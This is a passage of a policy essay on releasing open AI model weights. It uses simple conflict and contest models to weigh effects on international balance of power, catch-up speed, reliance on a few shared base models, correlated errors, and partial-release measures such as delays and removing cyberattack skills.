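A leading country can buy off a smaller one with access to its best model, but the offer is worth less if the smaller country can download a model nearly as good. A free model can also weaken balancing, because a finance ministry may see no reason to pay for a national laboratory, and without one the country never learns to train its own models.

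Anyone can keep an offline copy of a published model, which makes defeat less final. But if most holders run the same model, they share its flaws, so release makes conflict less decisive only if holders run different models.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software security, more effort on both sides helps attackers until defenders can cover nearly everything. By November, maintainers had fixed only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so that point is probably some way off. Releasing weights does help defenders whom no company would serve, and Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used open models to patch its systems after a security incident. In biology, trials and manufacture slow defenders down, and a better model does less to shorten those steps.

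Actors who can run more copies of a published model gain more from it. If the model triples the work each chip does, a holder of 100 chips gains the equivalent of 200 more chips, and a holder of 100,000 gains the equivalent of 200,000 more. The ratio between them stays at a thousand to one, so their chances against each other don't change in Tullock's formula, which depends on that ratio. In Hirshleifer's difference form, the larger holder's chances improve because the gap between them has grown.

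Releasing model weights can slow two of the feedback loops that make a lead grow. It gives followers a model that can help with their research, although the leader may have a better one in private. It also takes customers from closed developers, who would have spent the revenue on their next models. American companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). So far the competition hasn't stopped Anthropic from taking in $17 billion in a quarter.

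The clearest effect of releasing weights is that copying becomes easier. A follower with the weights doesn't have to distil or steal the model, and can examine its internal workings as well as its answers. In the catch-up model, this raises d, the speed at which followers close the gap.

Followers who expect to be able to download good models have less reason to attack a leader before its lead grows. But a leader that expects a release to erase its advantage has a reason to use that advantage first. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a conflict is 70 percent now and would be 55 percent after the release. By Powell's condition, attacking is worthwhile for the leader if the conflict would destroy less than about 13 percent of what is at stake. Frequent small releases are safer in this respect than a single large release.

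### Before, during and after rapid progress

The danger from a published model depends mostly on what it can do, while its effect on the balance depends on how it compares with the leader's best model. When progress speeds up, published models can become more dangerous even as they fall further behind the leader.

Before a period of rapid progress, a four-month-old model is still close to the frontier. Releasing its weights gives other countries and companies time to train engineers, set up hosting and adapt the model to their needs. Defenders also get practice against attacks that are not yet very sophisticated.

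During rapid progress, a leader four months ahead could be dozens of times as capable as its followers. Publishing a model four months behind the leader's would then do little to restore the balance, but that model might be the first that could guide an amateur through making a weapon. The leader could close the software gap by publishing its newest model, but it has the least reason to do so when it is winning. Releases by followers are therefore likely to bring the most danger and the least balance in this period. They may still help if several followers are close enough to use a published model for research that keeps them in the race.

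If progress later slows, published models can catch up with the frontier and stay there. Differences in hardware, factories and military strength would then matter more than differences in models. Releasing weights at that stage could spread the benefits of AI very widely, but it would come too late to restore the balance if a leader had already used its advantage to end it.

This gives some support to publishing weights freely now and more cautiously once AI clearly speeds up its own development. But outsiders may not recognise the change in time, since the strongest evidence of it would be inside private laboratories. Those laboratories would also profit from announcing that the time for openness had ended.

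### If open developers stop

Open release depends on decisions that companies and governments can reverse. Meta moved away from publishing its best models, then resumed in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Since the five strongest open models in September were all Chinese, such a restriction could have cut off much of the supply.

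If open developers stopped releasing models, people would keep the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind closed models. By Mozilla's figures, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. If closed models kept improving at the same rate, the ratio would be about eight after a year.

People could slow this decline by training old models further. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting the older Kimi K3 through much more late-stage training, which raised its score on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws from 33.3 to 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A government or large company with Kimi K3's weights could attempt something similar even if Moonshot never published another model. Someone with a few rented chips could not, so a halt in releases would first hurt the small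 holders that releasing weights was supposed to protect.

### Many products, few base models

The number of actors holding AI can hide how few models they rely on. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own agent, that the delivery company DoorDash gave lower-level work to a different Kimi model, and that the American developer Thinking Machines used a third to generate early training data. All three companies rely partly on Moonshot, which develops Kimi, though a customer might think of them as independent sources of AI.

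The House chairmen stress that dependence on Chinese models is hard to trace, because anyone can download a model, adapt it and rename it. The dependence does not show up in spending either. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, yet neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese model developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others.

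We can calculate the effective number of base models in the same way as the effective number of holders. A hundred companies of equal size have an effective number of 100. If 60 of them build on one model, 25 on another and 15 on a third, the effective number of base models is about 2.2.

When several AI systems share a base model, it is less likely that at least one of them is sound than if their bases were independent. Suppose each base model has a 20 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. With five independent bases, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one is flawed, but only about a 0.03 percent chance that all five are. If all five systems come from the same base, there is a 20 percent chance that all of them are flawed, leaving no sound system to check the others.

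Even separately developed models are less independent than this calculation assumes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, random errors would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the most accurate models also made very similar errors across companies and designs, so closed models can share blind spots too. Distillation probably increases this similarity, because a Chinese model trained on an American model's answers may learn its mistakes.

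Values can spread in the same way. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, warns that Chinese models carry security weaknesses and the Communist Party's ideology into foreign systems even if Beijing does nothing. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reported in *Two Loops* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen had the largest family of derived models on Hugging Face. Qi Dapeng, of the Chinese military's National Defense University, was much more favourable in a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calling DeepSeek's open models a seed of a multipolar world.

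Chinese open models may make other countries less dependent on American companies but more dependent on China. The House chairmen compare the situation with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which the United States paid billions to remove. But an American company that runs a downloaded model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. The supplier's power comes mainly from what it built into the model before release and from its choice whether to publish the next one.

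The chairmen's recommendations include an American open-model programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product that would let buyers see when two suppliers share a base. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That would reduce dependence on China, but it might leave those users with only one or two American base models. Requiring critical services to use at least two unrelated bases would address shared flaws more directly, although unrelated bases might be hard to find.

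### Partial release

Developers can also release a model's weights later, release a weaker version, give defenders a head start, or remove dangerous skills before release. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer but kept Muse Spark closed. *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (Oman Observer, 2026) described the two models as nearly identical.

A fixed delay before releasing weights keeps outsiders a constant distance behind the frontier and gives defenders time, but its value depends on how they use that time. If defenders know of 1,000 flaws and can repair 100 a month, a three-month delay still leaves 700 open when the weights come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available as a service twelve days before the deadline that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* set for publishing its weights. Twelve days is long enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but much too short for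 hospitals or power companies to update old systems. Basing the delay on repair progress would make more sense than fixing its length in advance, but a competitor could still publish first.

Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models and provide engineers to help it secure important systems. This would give defenders a head start without delaying the public release. The government would also have models that its citizens and most other countries don't yet have, and Zuckerberg accepts that this might give it an advantage for some time. Sharing early access with hospitals, software maintainers and foreign governments would spread that advantage, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

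Moonshot tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from learning to carry out cyberattacks by leaving material about them out of its training. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material. The released model still kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

This cut would hinder long, complicated attacks more than simple ones. If failures were random, an attacker with the released model could make up the difference on a single exploit by trying twice. But if an attack needed five such exploits in a row, with no second chances, its chance of success would fall from 61 to 35 percent.

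The effect of removing a skill from one model also depends on what other models people can download. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the cut lowered the best score available to attackers by less than five points. To lower it further, the other leading open developers would have to make similar cuts. Even then, a well-funded attacker with suitable data and enough chips could train the missing skill back into the published weights, so removing skills works better against amateurs than against governments.
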